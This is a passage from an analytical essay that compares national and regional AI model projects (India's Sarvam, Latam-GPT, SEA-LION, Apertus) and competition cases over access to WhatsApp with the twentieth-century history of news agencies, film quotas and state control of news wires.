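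It is harder to say whether any of these agencies changed the flow of news, because hardly anyone measured it before and after. CANA comes closest to allowing such a comparison. Its 20,000 words a day replaced a much smaller service that had passed through London, and small newspapers far from the Caribbean came to rely on it. Its clients still depended on Reuters for world news. In the early 2000s, Carlsson looked at the production and distribution of news as a whole and found no thorough change since the 1970s and little interest among newsrooms in sources other than the major agencies.

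AI assistants now offer small agencies a way to reach readers whose newspapers never bought their stories. An assistant that searches the web can cite an IPS feature or a Xinhua dispatch. Judging by Carragher's figures on state media, this seems so far to favour whoever publishes the most in a language and charges nothing for it. CANA sold its news to subscribers, so a search tool would have found a story only if a subscriber had put it online.

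## National, regional and open AI models as alternatives

The founders of PANA and CANA had to pay for reporters and telephone lines before editors could rely on their copy. An AI developer can avoid most of the equivalent early expense by starting from an open-weight model. Since 2023, governments, universities and companies in many countries have adapted such models or trained their own. They want assistants that handle their languages and history well and stay available if a foreign company or government cuts off access.

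The usual name for this aim is AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the term as politically powerful but ambiguous, since few people think a country can make everything itself. It suggests the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in its own interests. By that standard, a project can succeed using a good deal of foreign technology, as long as the country could replace it.

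### Four ways to build

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive option. It takes trillions of words of text and thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and leading AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on it.

Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training a new one, because the maker of the base model has already paid for the training that gave it general knowledge. Developers download the model and train it further on text in the languages and about the places they care about. This extra training can damage the model's general knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

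A country can also build language data and tests instead of its own model. People record speech, digitise libraries, get permission from publishers, and write questions that reveal what models get wrong. Any developer can use the data and tests, so they may improve ChatGPT as much as a domestic model.

The last option is a local search index with an assistant that runs on someone else's model. The builders copy a country's news sites, court records and radio transcripts into an index, rank them by their own rules, and connect the assistant to it. They don't train a model, but a large index can still be expensive. The European Union gave €8.5 million to OpenWebSearch.eu, a shared index for Europe, more than fifteen times the reported cost of Latam-GPT, an adapted model for Latin America.

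| Approach | Examples | What the builder still gets from others |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Apertus (Switzerland), Sarvam 105B (India) | Chips, mostly Nvidia's |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Latam-GPT, recent versions of SEA-LION (Singapore) | Base model, chips, usually a cloud service |
| Language data and tests | Masakhane (Africa) | Models that use the data, and often donors' money |
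| Local index and assistant | OpenWebSearch.eu (the index only) | The model, and chips or paid access to run it |

In all four cases, most people would reach the assistant through an app store or WhatsApp, on a phone that runs Google's or Apple's software. A new news agency had to persuade a few hundred editors, but the developers of a new assistant have to persuade millions of people to open it instead of the one they already use. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* examines dependence at each layer and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government decides which foreign inputs it can accept and cooperates with others on the rest.

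### India's programme and the Sarvam dispute

India has the largest programme among these cases. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time), which also pays for shared computing, data sets, training and finance for startups. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the mission has approved 20 models from 12 startups. Chariot-1, which a company called Chariot developed under the mission, came out on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

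An official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading foreign ones, but the article cites no test for this figure. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) calls the Indian models the weakest as well as the cheapest. It counted 257 AI models on sale worldwide in August 2026, two of them Indian, and reported that American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work.

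Sarvam, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023, is the best known of the 12. It trained its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models from scratch in India, and its products cover 22 Indian languages. It has raised about $349 million, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The Indian technology firm HCLTech led the latest round, and Nvidia, which makes the chips Sarvam runs on, invested $75 million.

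Sarvam says it handles more than two million conversations a day. Even if each one came from a different person, it would have about 60 million monthly users, compared with 330 million for ChatGPT in India and 229 million for Gemini. Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026 was ₹45.1 crore, and Indians spent two and a half times as much on ChatGPT in the following quarter. But like a news agency, Sarvam supplies other organisations, so many of its users may not know its name. Its technology runs voice services for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and an insurer is deploying its agents to 80 million customers.

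On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, which lets Indian companies run AI models on chips in India. Six of the eight models on offer were Chinese, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and only one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, 2026). The next day, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

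Critics asked why Sarvam, a company with government support, was selling Chinese models. According to Amar Ujala's Hindi report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused its help, and Sarvam said the platform ran on chips it had bought with private money. Bordoloi defends the company because the income could keep it alive while it does slower research on its own models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the bigger fault is a policy that backs chosen companies without building an industry around them.

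The arrangement resembles that of national news agencies, which bought reports from Reuters and AFP and passed on a selection. Data stays in India, and Sarvam can replace one supplier's model with another's, but the information the models contain about India still depends on choices made in Hangzhou and Beijing. Officials may now tell critical government departments to avoid foreign models completely. That would give Indian developers steady customers, as French state money did for AFP, but it would not show that anyone else prefers their models.

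### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a much cheaper project with many more partners. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), the official account, puts the project's funding at about $550,000, mostly from CAF, a regional development bank. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, which by a later count has contributors from about 60 institutions in 15 countries. President Gabriel Boric presented the model in February 2026, and the developers published its parameters on 1 June. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, described it as a base for local applications and said it was not meant to compete with the large global models.

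Latam-GPT's developers built it on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, so they release it under Meta's licence, as Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) shows. In the talk *LatamGPT* (2026), team member Florez describes the hardware as 128 to 256 Nvidia H200 chips. The first training ran on Amazon's cloud. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reported a plan to run later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile, but by October 2026 the model was running on Microsoft's cloud. That month Microsoft promised $250,000 in cloud credits, nearly half the project's original budget, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

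Latin America has few sources of computing power of its own. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), on an index of AI in the region, reports that Brazil has about nine-tenths of the region's capacity in graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and that Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil.

LatamGPT's developers published the model without any test results, so a language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov tested it and reported the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. The comparison included Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish, and scores are percentages.

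| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture, 104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture, 500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (general academic questions) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

After its extra training, Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than Llama on regional culture but nearly sixteen points lower on general questions. The blogger suspects that catastrophic forgetting caused the loss but cannot confirm it, because CENIA has not released the version from before the final stage of training. CENIA's project also produced CHOCLO, the test on which Latam-GPT came first, and another AI model graded the answers to both cultural tests. Gemma's lead on the human-reviewed Trueque questions suggests that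 a good general model may serve a Chilean student better than a regional one, even on Chilean subjects.

Hardly anyone seems to use LatamGPT directly. In late July 2026, its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 891 downloads. That slightly understates its use, because a 70-billion-parameter model is too big for most people's computers and they may use it through a hosting firm instead. A small tool from the same team, which estimates how predictable a text is, had more than twice as many downloads. In October there was still no finished application for the public.

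Government interest has also shifted. Boric left office in March 2026. On 17 November OpenAI announced a partnership with the Chilean government to bring AI into public administration and train civil servants. The partnership is led by the same science ministry that had supported Latam-GPT, and the US Department of Commerce is supporting it through a programme that promotes American exports. Chile may reasonably want both projects, but only OpenAI offers a product that civil servants can use today. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) had warned that Latam-GPT's future would depend on political will to keep investing.

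### Singapore, Africa and Switzerland

Southeast Asia's main effort is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), run by the state programme AI Singapore. In 2023, Singapore's government set aside S$70 million for the wider national effort. The developers trained the first versions from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched to adapting Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In late 2025 they released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even a rich government with long-term funding decided that training from scratch was not worth it. Other developers have made some use of SEA-LION, including the Indonesian company GoTo, which built an Indonesian model from it.

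African researchers have put more of their effort into data. Masakhane, a network of volunteers and academics that began in 2019, has produced translated texts and tests in dozens of African languages, often with foundation and company money. Lelapa AI, a South African startup, trained a small model called InkubaLM from scratch in 2024, on less than a hundredth as much text as Latam-GPT's developers added to Llama. In Kenya, a model called UlizaLlama helps provide health services to Swahili-speaking expectant mothers (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Its developer, the charity Jacaranda Health, adapted it from Llama and already ran a messaging service for these women, so the model had willing users from the start, as CANA did.

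Apertus, from Switzerland, is the strongest case for public ownership. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on a publicly owned supercomputer with Nvidia chips, using 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than a thousand languages. They also published the training data and methods, which Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek do not do in full. In the developers' own tests, the larger version performed about as well as Llama 3.1, which Meta had released fourteen months earlier. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses, and a non-profit project runs a public chat page, but it is unclear how many people use either.

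Portugal has followed with AMALIA, a fully open model for European Portuguese (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026, *AMALIA Technical Report*). Switzerland and Portugal also depended on foreign news agencies, but their governments could pay for what Chile had to get from a development bank and Microsoft.

### Whether general models have caught up

The case for national and regional models was strongest when general models performed poorly in most languages other than English. Whether that case still holds depends largely on the language.

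Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, wrote 23,499 multiple-choice questions about the cultures of 20 Latin American countries, and a similar set about Spain. Every model they tested did better on Spain. Mistral's largest model scored 85.4 per cent on Spanish-speaking Latin America and 87.6 on Spain, a gap of 2.2 points. The gap was 5.8 points for Mistral's small model, so making a model bigger seems to narrow it. PatagonIA, a Chilean model, scored 82.0 per cent on Latin America, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and behind Mistral's medium model.

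The questions came from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. The scores therefore measure recall of a well-known source, and could overstate a model's accuracy on places and people that Wikipedia covers badly. Still, they suggest that a regional model in Spanish or Portuguese would bring little improvement in language and only a modest one in culture.

Smaller languages can gain more from this kind of training. HiTZ, a Basque research centre, trained the same Llama 3.1 on Basque text to make Latxa. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* reports that Latxa beat the original Llama by a large margin and ranked third in a public contest, behind versions of Claude and GPT-4. Basque has few speakers and Llama had probably seen little Basque text, so there was much more room for improvement than in Spanish. The models Latxa competed against in that contest are now old.

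Researchers connected with Masakhane built IrokoBench in 2024 by having people translate questions on mathematics, logic and general knowledge into 17 African languages. Even the best models did much worse in these languages than in English. Open-weight models also did much worse than commercial ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to adapt an open-weight model. Newer models have improved, but the benchmark doesn't measure performance in the hundreds of other African languages.

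Developers' efforts remain very uneven across languages. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and data sets on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin had ten models for some 85 million speakers. The concentration increased between 2020 and 2025, and English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year. The count measures developers' effort, and many of the models may be poor. A single good general model could also serve a language without its own model. But so far, Igbo speakers cannot rely on either the market or a Nigerian state programme. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, review earlier studies and find the same weakness for languages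 such as Kazakh.

This evidence favours spending on data and tests before models in most poor countries. vgaraujov makes the same argument about Latam-GPT, whose collection of regional texts will stay useful long after the model's parameters are out of date. Developers can use the texts to adapt the next base model or let an assistant search them. The drawback is that the biggest companies will probably benefit most from good public data, because they have the most users.

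### When the state owns the model

Editors ignored much of the copy from the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool because they expected it to consist of official statements. A model that a government owns or funds could be worse, since it can slant thousands of private conversations with no published text for outsiders to check.

China offers the clearest evidence that national models can carry a government's views. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese assistants often refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The agency promotes American AI, so its choice of questions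 deserves some suspicion. But it used downloaded copies, so the slant must be in the models' parameters and not only in any filter on DeepSeek's website. An Indian or Kenyan company that hosts the models will therefore get the slant too.

Governments can also put pressure on private, foreign owners of AI models. In early 2024, Google's Gemini gave a user an answer stating that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. India's technology ministry then advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement within about two weeks, after startups protested. Google could wait, but a startup that depends on the same government for chips and contracts might have changed its model instead.

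Some national models come from governments that punish criticism. International Intrigue's *Should all countries launch their own LLMs?* describes two of them, the Emirati Falcon and the Saudi ALLaM, as projects in regional sovereignty. Their origin is a reason to test them on political questions, though it does not prove that they censor.

Supporters of public AI reply that public ownership need not mean control by ministers. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, asks for public access, public accountability and permanent public goods, on the model of libraries and public broadcasters. Others have proposed that several middle-sized countries jointly fund one developer, as European governments did with Airbus. With several owners, no single government could easily order a change. CANA's private majority was meant to give the same protection, and the involvement of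 60 institutions gives Latam-GPT some of it.

Open training data offers a protection that news agencies never did. Critics of Apertus can search its training data, while nobody outside Reuters could inspect its editors' reasons. But someone with time and skill still has to look, and propaganda can enter the data through ordinary web pages, as Waight, Yang and colleagues found with Chinese state media. Having several owners can also leave a project short of money, as happened with CANA. As a modest safeguard, outside researchers could ask every publicly funded model the same questions about its funder and publish the answers.

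### Depending on Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models are popular bases for local projects because they are capable and free to download. An open-weight model is a safer import than a wire service or a paid interface because a foreign company can't withdraw a copy already stored on an Indian server. But a local project still depends on the developer for newer versions.

The Chinese models also had weaknesses in local knowledge. On Karmim and colleagues' Latin American questions, Alibaba's large Qwen3 scored 75.8 per cent and Moonshot's Kimi K2 71.6, well below the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini, at 81.5. Qwen3.6 came last on both of vgaraujov's cultural tests. An OpenAI model wrote Karmim and colleagues' questions, which may have favoured GPT-4.1 mini, and Moonshot and Alibaba have since released newer models, so the gap may be smaller now.

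Governments in Beijing and Washington could both interrupt the supply. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology already released as open source. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules keep this exemption, the models in Token Factory are probably safe. Their successors would depend on how easily the ministry grants licences and whether Chinese companies still want to give their best models away.

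A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. It requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely. American officials aimed the rule at Chinese companies, but it could also mean that developers in other countries, such as Kenya, wait longer for the next free model.

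There are more alternatives than a year ago. In October, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which it pitches as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Those tests are little evidence of how well either model handles Swahili or Quechua, and few universities in poor countries could afford to run a model of Large 4's size. But a project that keeps its own data and tests can switch from one country's base model to another's, as AI Singapore has done, so no single government can cut it off.

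### Changing the sources without changing the model

The search index determines which newspapers an assistant uses to answer a question about last week's news, so none of these models would change the sources by itself. If the reader in Lima asked Latam-GPT about the mining strike and the model used a commercial search service, it would probably retrieve the same two newspapers and the same press release as ChatGPT.

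A Peruvian index could include the radio station near the mine, transcribe its interviews from Quechua, and rank them high for questions about that district. It could work with any model, including a foreign one. Researchers could measure the effect by connecting the same model to a commercial index and then to the local one, asking the questions Kerche and colleagues wrote, and comparing the share of domestic sources and the effective number of outlets. The comparison would also show whether using more local sources makes the answers worse.

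Somebody has to decide which sites a local index includes and how it ranks them. A government that would interfere with a national model could as easily remove an opposition newspaper from a national index. Several competing indexes, or one that a university or a group of publishers runs under published rules, would reduce that danger.

The index also needs an assistant that people use, and Latam-GPT's few downloads suggest that a new Peruvian one would struggle to attract users. Connecting the index to ChatGPT or Gemini would reach millions of people at once and is technically fairly easy, since these assistants can already query outside services. But OpenAI and Google decide which sources their assistants consult by default, and they have little reason to prefer a Peruvian index unless it improves answers that users care about or a law requires it.

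## Laws that bind the dominant companies

A law could require OpenAI or Google to consult a Peruvian index, but it would work only if the company lost something by breaking it. Governments, courts and competitors tried four ways of binding the dominant suppliers of news and entertainment. They ended agreements that divided the world into territories, made a news agency admit its members' competitors, put a state body between foreign agencies and local newspapers, and made broadcasters and cinemas carry domestic work. All four have counterparts for AI assistants.

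### How AP broke up the cartel

For decades, AP's contract with Reuters, Havas and Wolff confined it almost entirely to the United States. Kent Cooper, who ran AP from 1925, recalled in a memoir that the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Nación* had asked AP for news in 1914, because Havas was sending it only the French side of the war. AP did not reply, because the contract reserved South America for Havas.

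United Press had no such contract and was free to sell to newspapers in South America and Japan. AP's members could see this domestic competitor growing abroad while their own agency did not. AP won the right to sell in South America around the end of the First World War. In 1933 Cooper signed a contract with Rengo, the successor to Japan's Kokusai agency, in territory that Reuters considered its own. Sir Roderick Jones, the head of Reuters, gave notice to end the contract with AP, apparently expecting AP to back down. But Reuters needed American news more than AP needed Reuters, so Jones sailed to New York and in February 1934 signed an agreement that let both agencies sell anywhere.

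No court or government forced Reuters to do this. AP could risk a break because American newspapers paid most of its costs, but agencies with small home markets could not. Rengo gained a choice of suppliers, but in 1936 the Japanese government merged it into Domei, a national agency that served the state. Forty years later AP was one of the big four, and the ministers in New Delhi were complaining about it much as Cooper had once complained about Reuters.

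American AI assistants compete in nearly every country outside China, and there is no sign that AI companies have divided the world by agreement. The closest parallel to such an agreement is a contract that reserves a phone or browser for one company's product. Google paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. Amit Mehta, an American federal judge, found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from exclusive contracts for search or Gemini, but still let it pay for default placement. A small country such as Paraguay could pass the same ban, but Apple negotiates such deals for the whole world or large regions and would have little reason to rewrite one for a market that small.

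### Associated Press v. United States

While AP fought exclusive territories abroad, its own rules protected its members from competition at home. The by-laws of the cooperative, which had more than 1,200 member newspapers, barred members from giving AP news to non-members and let a member object when a local competitor applied to join. The applicant then needed a majority vote of all members and had to pay a sum based on what AP's members in its city had paid since 1900. For a morning paper in Chicago, this came to more than $400,000.

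Marshall Field, a department-store heir, launched the *Chicago Sun* in December 1941 to compete with the *Chicago Tribune*, an AP member. AP's members voted against admitting the *Sun*, and in 1942 the Justice Department sued AP under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. AP argued that the First Amendment protected its choice of members, and that the *Sun* could buy news from UP or the International News Service.

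In June 1945 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". The government did not have to prove that a newspaper could not survive without AP, only that the by-laws put competitors at a serious disadvantage. The Court left AP free to set conditions for membership, as long as they did not depend on whether the applicant competed with a member.

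AP changed its by-laws and admitted the *Sun*. The judgment passes the first two tests, because the courts enforced it and newspapers used it. It did much less to reduce dependence on a few suppliers, and may even have increased it. UP and the International News Service had sold to newspapers that AP excluded, and the judgment removed part of that advantage. They merged in 1958 to form UPI, although the International News Service had other troubles too. The judgment also gave no rights to newspapers outside the United States, so an editor in Lagos still had to accept AP's terms.

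Mehta's ruling on Google is the closest parallel to this one in the AI field. It bans exclusive contracts and orders Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with "qualified competitors", which could include AI companies. Google appealed in January 2026. An assistant with its own copy of the index could rank a Peruvian radio station higher than Google does. But applicants must meet American data security and national security requirements and show that they plan to compete in search, so a university in Lima would probably not qualify.

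### Meta closes WhatsApp to competitors

Until January 2026, people could add ChatGPT, Perplexity or a smaller assistant as a contact on WhatsApp and send it questions. Their makers connected through the WhatsApp Business interface, which shops and airlines use to message customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would ban general-purpose assistants from the interface starting on 15 January. Shops could keep their customer-service bots, but Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, would be the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

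Italy was the first to act. On 24 December, the order announced in the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) made Meta suspend its terms banning third-party AI chatbots from WhatsApp, before they took full effect. The authority was already investigating Meta for giving Meta AI greater prominence in WhatsApp. According to TechCrunch's *Brazil orders Meta to suspend policy banning third-party AI chatbots from WhatsApp*, Meta then told AI companies they could keep serving users in Italy.

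In November 2025 two small companies, Luzia from Spain and Zapia from Colombia, complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the new terms could close the Brazilian market for assistants that work through messaging apps. WhatsApp has more than 150 million users in Brazil, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*. CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend the terms on 12 January. Meta won an injunction that paused the order, but a federal judge revoked it, reasoning that the terms would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. In March CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order and rejected Meta's argument that chatbots could overload its systems.

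Meta then let competitors back in for a fee. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update* gives the fee as $0.0625 a message from 11 March. At that price, a user who received ten replies a day would cost an assistant's maker nearly $19 a month, and most people pay nothing for their assistants. In April CADE decided that the fee broke its order, because a high enough price can exclude competitors as effectively as a ban. It upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais until Meta complied.

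The European Union reached the same conclusion in June. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) orders Meta to restore the free access that existed before October 2025. This was the second time the Commission had used its current powers to act before finishing a competition case. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, argued that if the Commission waited years for a final decision, one company might already have won the market.

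| | Italy | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 24 December 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| What Meta had to do | Suspend the ban | Suspend the ban, then drop the fee | Restore free access on the old terms |
| Meta's response | Exempted users in Italy | Went to court, then charged a fee | Appealed |
| Stage of the case | Temporary order during the investigation | Temporary order, with a daily fine | Temporary order until June 2029 at the latest |

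None of these orders is a final ruling that Meta broke the law. In July, the Brazilian law firm Baptista still described CADE's order as temporary in *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE* (2026). Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta, says that Meta filed its European appeal at the EU's General Court in August. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court decides that it should. In 2001, the court suspended the Commission's temporary order against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The Commission later withdrew that order.

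Meta's best argument is that its competitors do not need WhatsApp, since ChatGPT became the most popular assistant through its own website and app. The Commission rejected this argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision that came out in October. The argument is weaker for Luzia and Zapia than for OpenAI, because few people search an app store for an assistant they have never heard of. Meta also objects to giving away a service that other businesses pay for. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes its complaint of "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay."

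European law also treats a dominant company more severely for withdrawing access than for never offering it. Steptoe explains that to condemn a first refusal, the Commission generally has to prove that competitors cannot do without access, whereas it can condemn a withdrawal more easily. This sensibly protects businesses that have relied on an open service, but it gives a cautious company a reason to keep its next service closed from the start.

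The orders may do little to change where answers come from. Ribera pointed out that half the complainants were American companies, so free access to WhatsApp helps ChatGPT as well as Zapia. A small assistant may also run on an American model and use the same search results. But free access could matter a great deal for a Peruvian assistant connected to a local index, because people in Peru could use it without installing anything, on an app they already open every day.

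Brazil shows that a middle-income country can enforce open access, though its penalties are light. Its daily fine is worth roughly $45,000 to $50,000, about a ten-thousandth of Meta's average daily revenue in 2025, while the European Commission can charge up to 5 per cent of average daily revenue. In 2021 South Africa's Competition Tribunal also temporarily stopped Meta from removing GovChat, a service for contacting public bodies, from WhatsApp. Nigeria fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy terms. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but it stayed. Malawi would find it harder to enforce such rules alone, and might do better through the regional competition authority that covers 21 countries in eastern and southern Africa.

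A bill backed by Brazil's government would also let CADE set rules for the largest technology companies before a dispute arises. In October, Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026) reported that the United States was resisting the bill and that a more right-wing Congress could block it in 2027. The Chamber of Deputies has since passed it, according to Magalhães's *PL das big techs* (2026), and it now needs the Senate's approval. The EU already has such a law, the Digital Markets Act, but Steptoe notes that none of its listed duties quite fitted the WhatsApp dispute. Legislators had included a duty to connect with other messaging services but had not thought of AI assistants.

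### When the state bought the wire

After independence, Kenya and Tanzania instead brought the international news agencies' services under state control so that their governments could decide how foreign news entered the country (Brennan, 2015, *The Cold War battle over global news in East Africa*). In the late 1950s, a single newspaper group had owned the leading papers in Kenya, Tanganyika and Uganda and bought Reuters' service for £8,000 a year. Kenya created a state news agency at independence in December 1963, and Tanzania later set up one called Shihata. By 1969 Africa had at least 27 official or semi-official news services.

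These governments could enforce the arrangement because Reuters wanted their money and permission to operate. Reuters typically charged £12,000 a year in the more developed African countries, where it kept a full-time journalist, and £5,000 in smaller ones where it did not. Even a poor government could afford that. A state agency with the only contract could decide which reports reached newspapers.

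Brennan finds that, contrary to expectation, Reuters presented itself as a company that helped new states and ended up with more control over the supply of information across Africa than before. African leaders preferred its commercial model of news to UNESCO's political one because it suited their diplomacy and politics better. Perhaps a president who had trouble with both Washington and Moscow found it convenient to buy foreign news from a company and remove the awkward parts at home. State control gave governments a say over what came in but did not make them less dependent on the supplier.

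It also did little for news going the other way. In 1968 Reuters was spending only about £175 a month on cables from Tanzania, a country of some 12 million people, and roughly the same on the correspondents and freelances who wrote them.

Routing foreign news through government offices led to censorship. An editor who buys directly from Reuters and AFP can compare the two and print a report that embarrasses a minister. If both services come through a government office, an official can remove the report before any editor sees it. India went further in 1976, during the state of emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government merged the country's four news agencies into one called Samachar. Her successors split it up two years later. In 2004 Nigeria's broadcasting regulator banned local stations from relaying foreign news programmes live, which cut off listeners who relied on them for independent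 reporting.

### Blocking and licensing assistants

A government cannot filter ChatGPT's answers as it filtered the news wires, so it can either block the whole service or allow it only if the company controls the answers itself.

China does both. The authorities block many foreign websites, and domestic companies must register their assistants before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for them to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Kenyan officials in the 1960s had to read the news wire every day to censor it, whereas Chinese companies do most of that work in advance, at their own expense.

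Democracies have used blocking more narrowly. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there at the end of March 2023 and let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within weeks, after Grok's owner promised new safeguards. Brazil's data protection agency, which had suspended live broadcasts on Discord, said in August that it would check whether ChatGPT and other services obeyed the country's internet law, according to *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026).

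Blocking is the easiest power for small and poor countries to use, since a government only has to instruct its telecoms companies. Some people will get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, but most will not bother. The threat of a block is most effective when the company can fix the fault cheaply and other governments are complaining too. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia had both advantages.

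A threat to block an assistant over its choice of sources would be harder to carry out. If Malawi blocked ChatGPT until it cited more Malawian newspapers, OpenAI would lose few paying customers, while students and small businesses would lose a useful tool. OpenAI might improve its sources, but it might instead wait for users to complain to their government. A licence could specify the sources more precisely, but the ministry that issued it could use it to exclude an opposition newspaper. The safest licences would cover only what a court can check, such as whether a company has a local representative and answers complaints.

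### What quotas did for films, music and television

Governments have more experience with requiring cinemas and broadcasters to show a minimum share of domestic content. Britain's Cinematograph Films Act of 1927 required cinemas to show a share of British films that rose from 5 to 20 per cent over about a decade. American distributors also had to handle a share of British films, and many met the requirement with the cheapest ones they could commission, which the trade called "quota quickies". British film production grew several times over. The quota kept studios and crews in work, but many of the films were poor, and in 1938 Parliament set a minimum cost for films that counted towards it.

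South Korea required cinemas to show Korean films on up to 146 days a year. Even so, Korean films' share of admissions fell to about 16 per cent in 1993. That year film-makers began to monitor cinemas themselves, because many cinemas had been ignoring the rule. Korean films recovered over the next decade, helped by new investment and better films. The government halved the quota in 2006, before trade talks with the United States, and Korean films still took around half of admissions in most of the years before the pandemic. The quota may have protected the industry until it could compete, but it did not create the audience for Korean films.

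Canada has had the most lasting success with music. Since 1971 its radio stations have had to play a minimum share of Canadian recordings, at first 30 per cent. Listeners could not skip these songs without changing the station, so the rule directly affected what they heard. The European Union's television rules call for broadcasters to give most of their airtime to European works but exclude news from the calculation, so they are a poorer guide to assistants than they may appear. Lawmakers were protecting drama and film, and they did not want to tell newsrooms which countries to cover.

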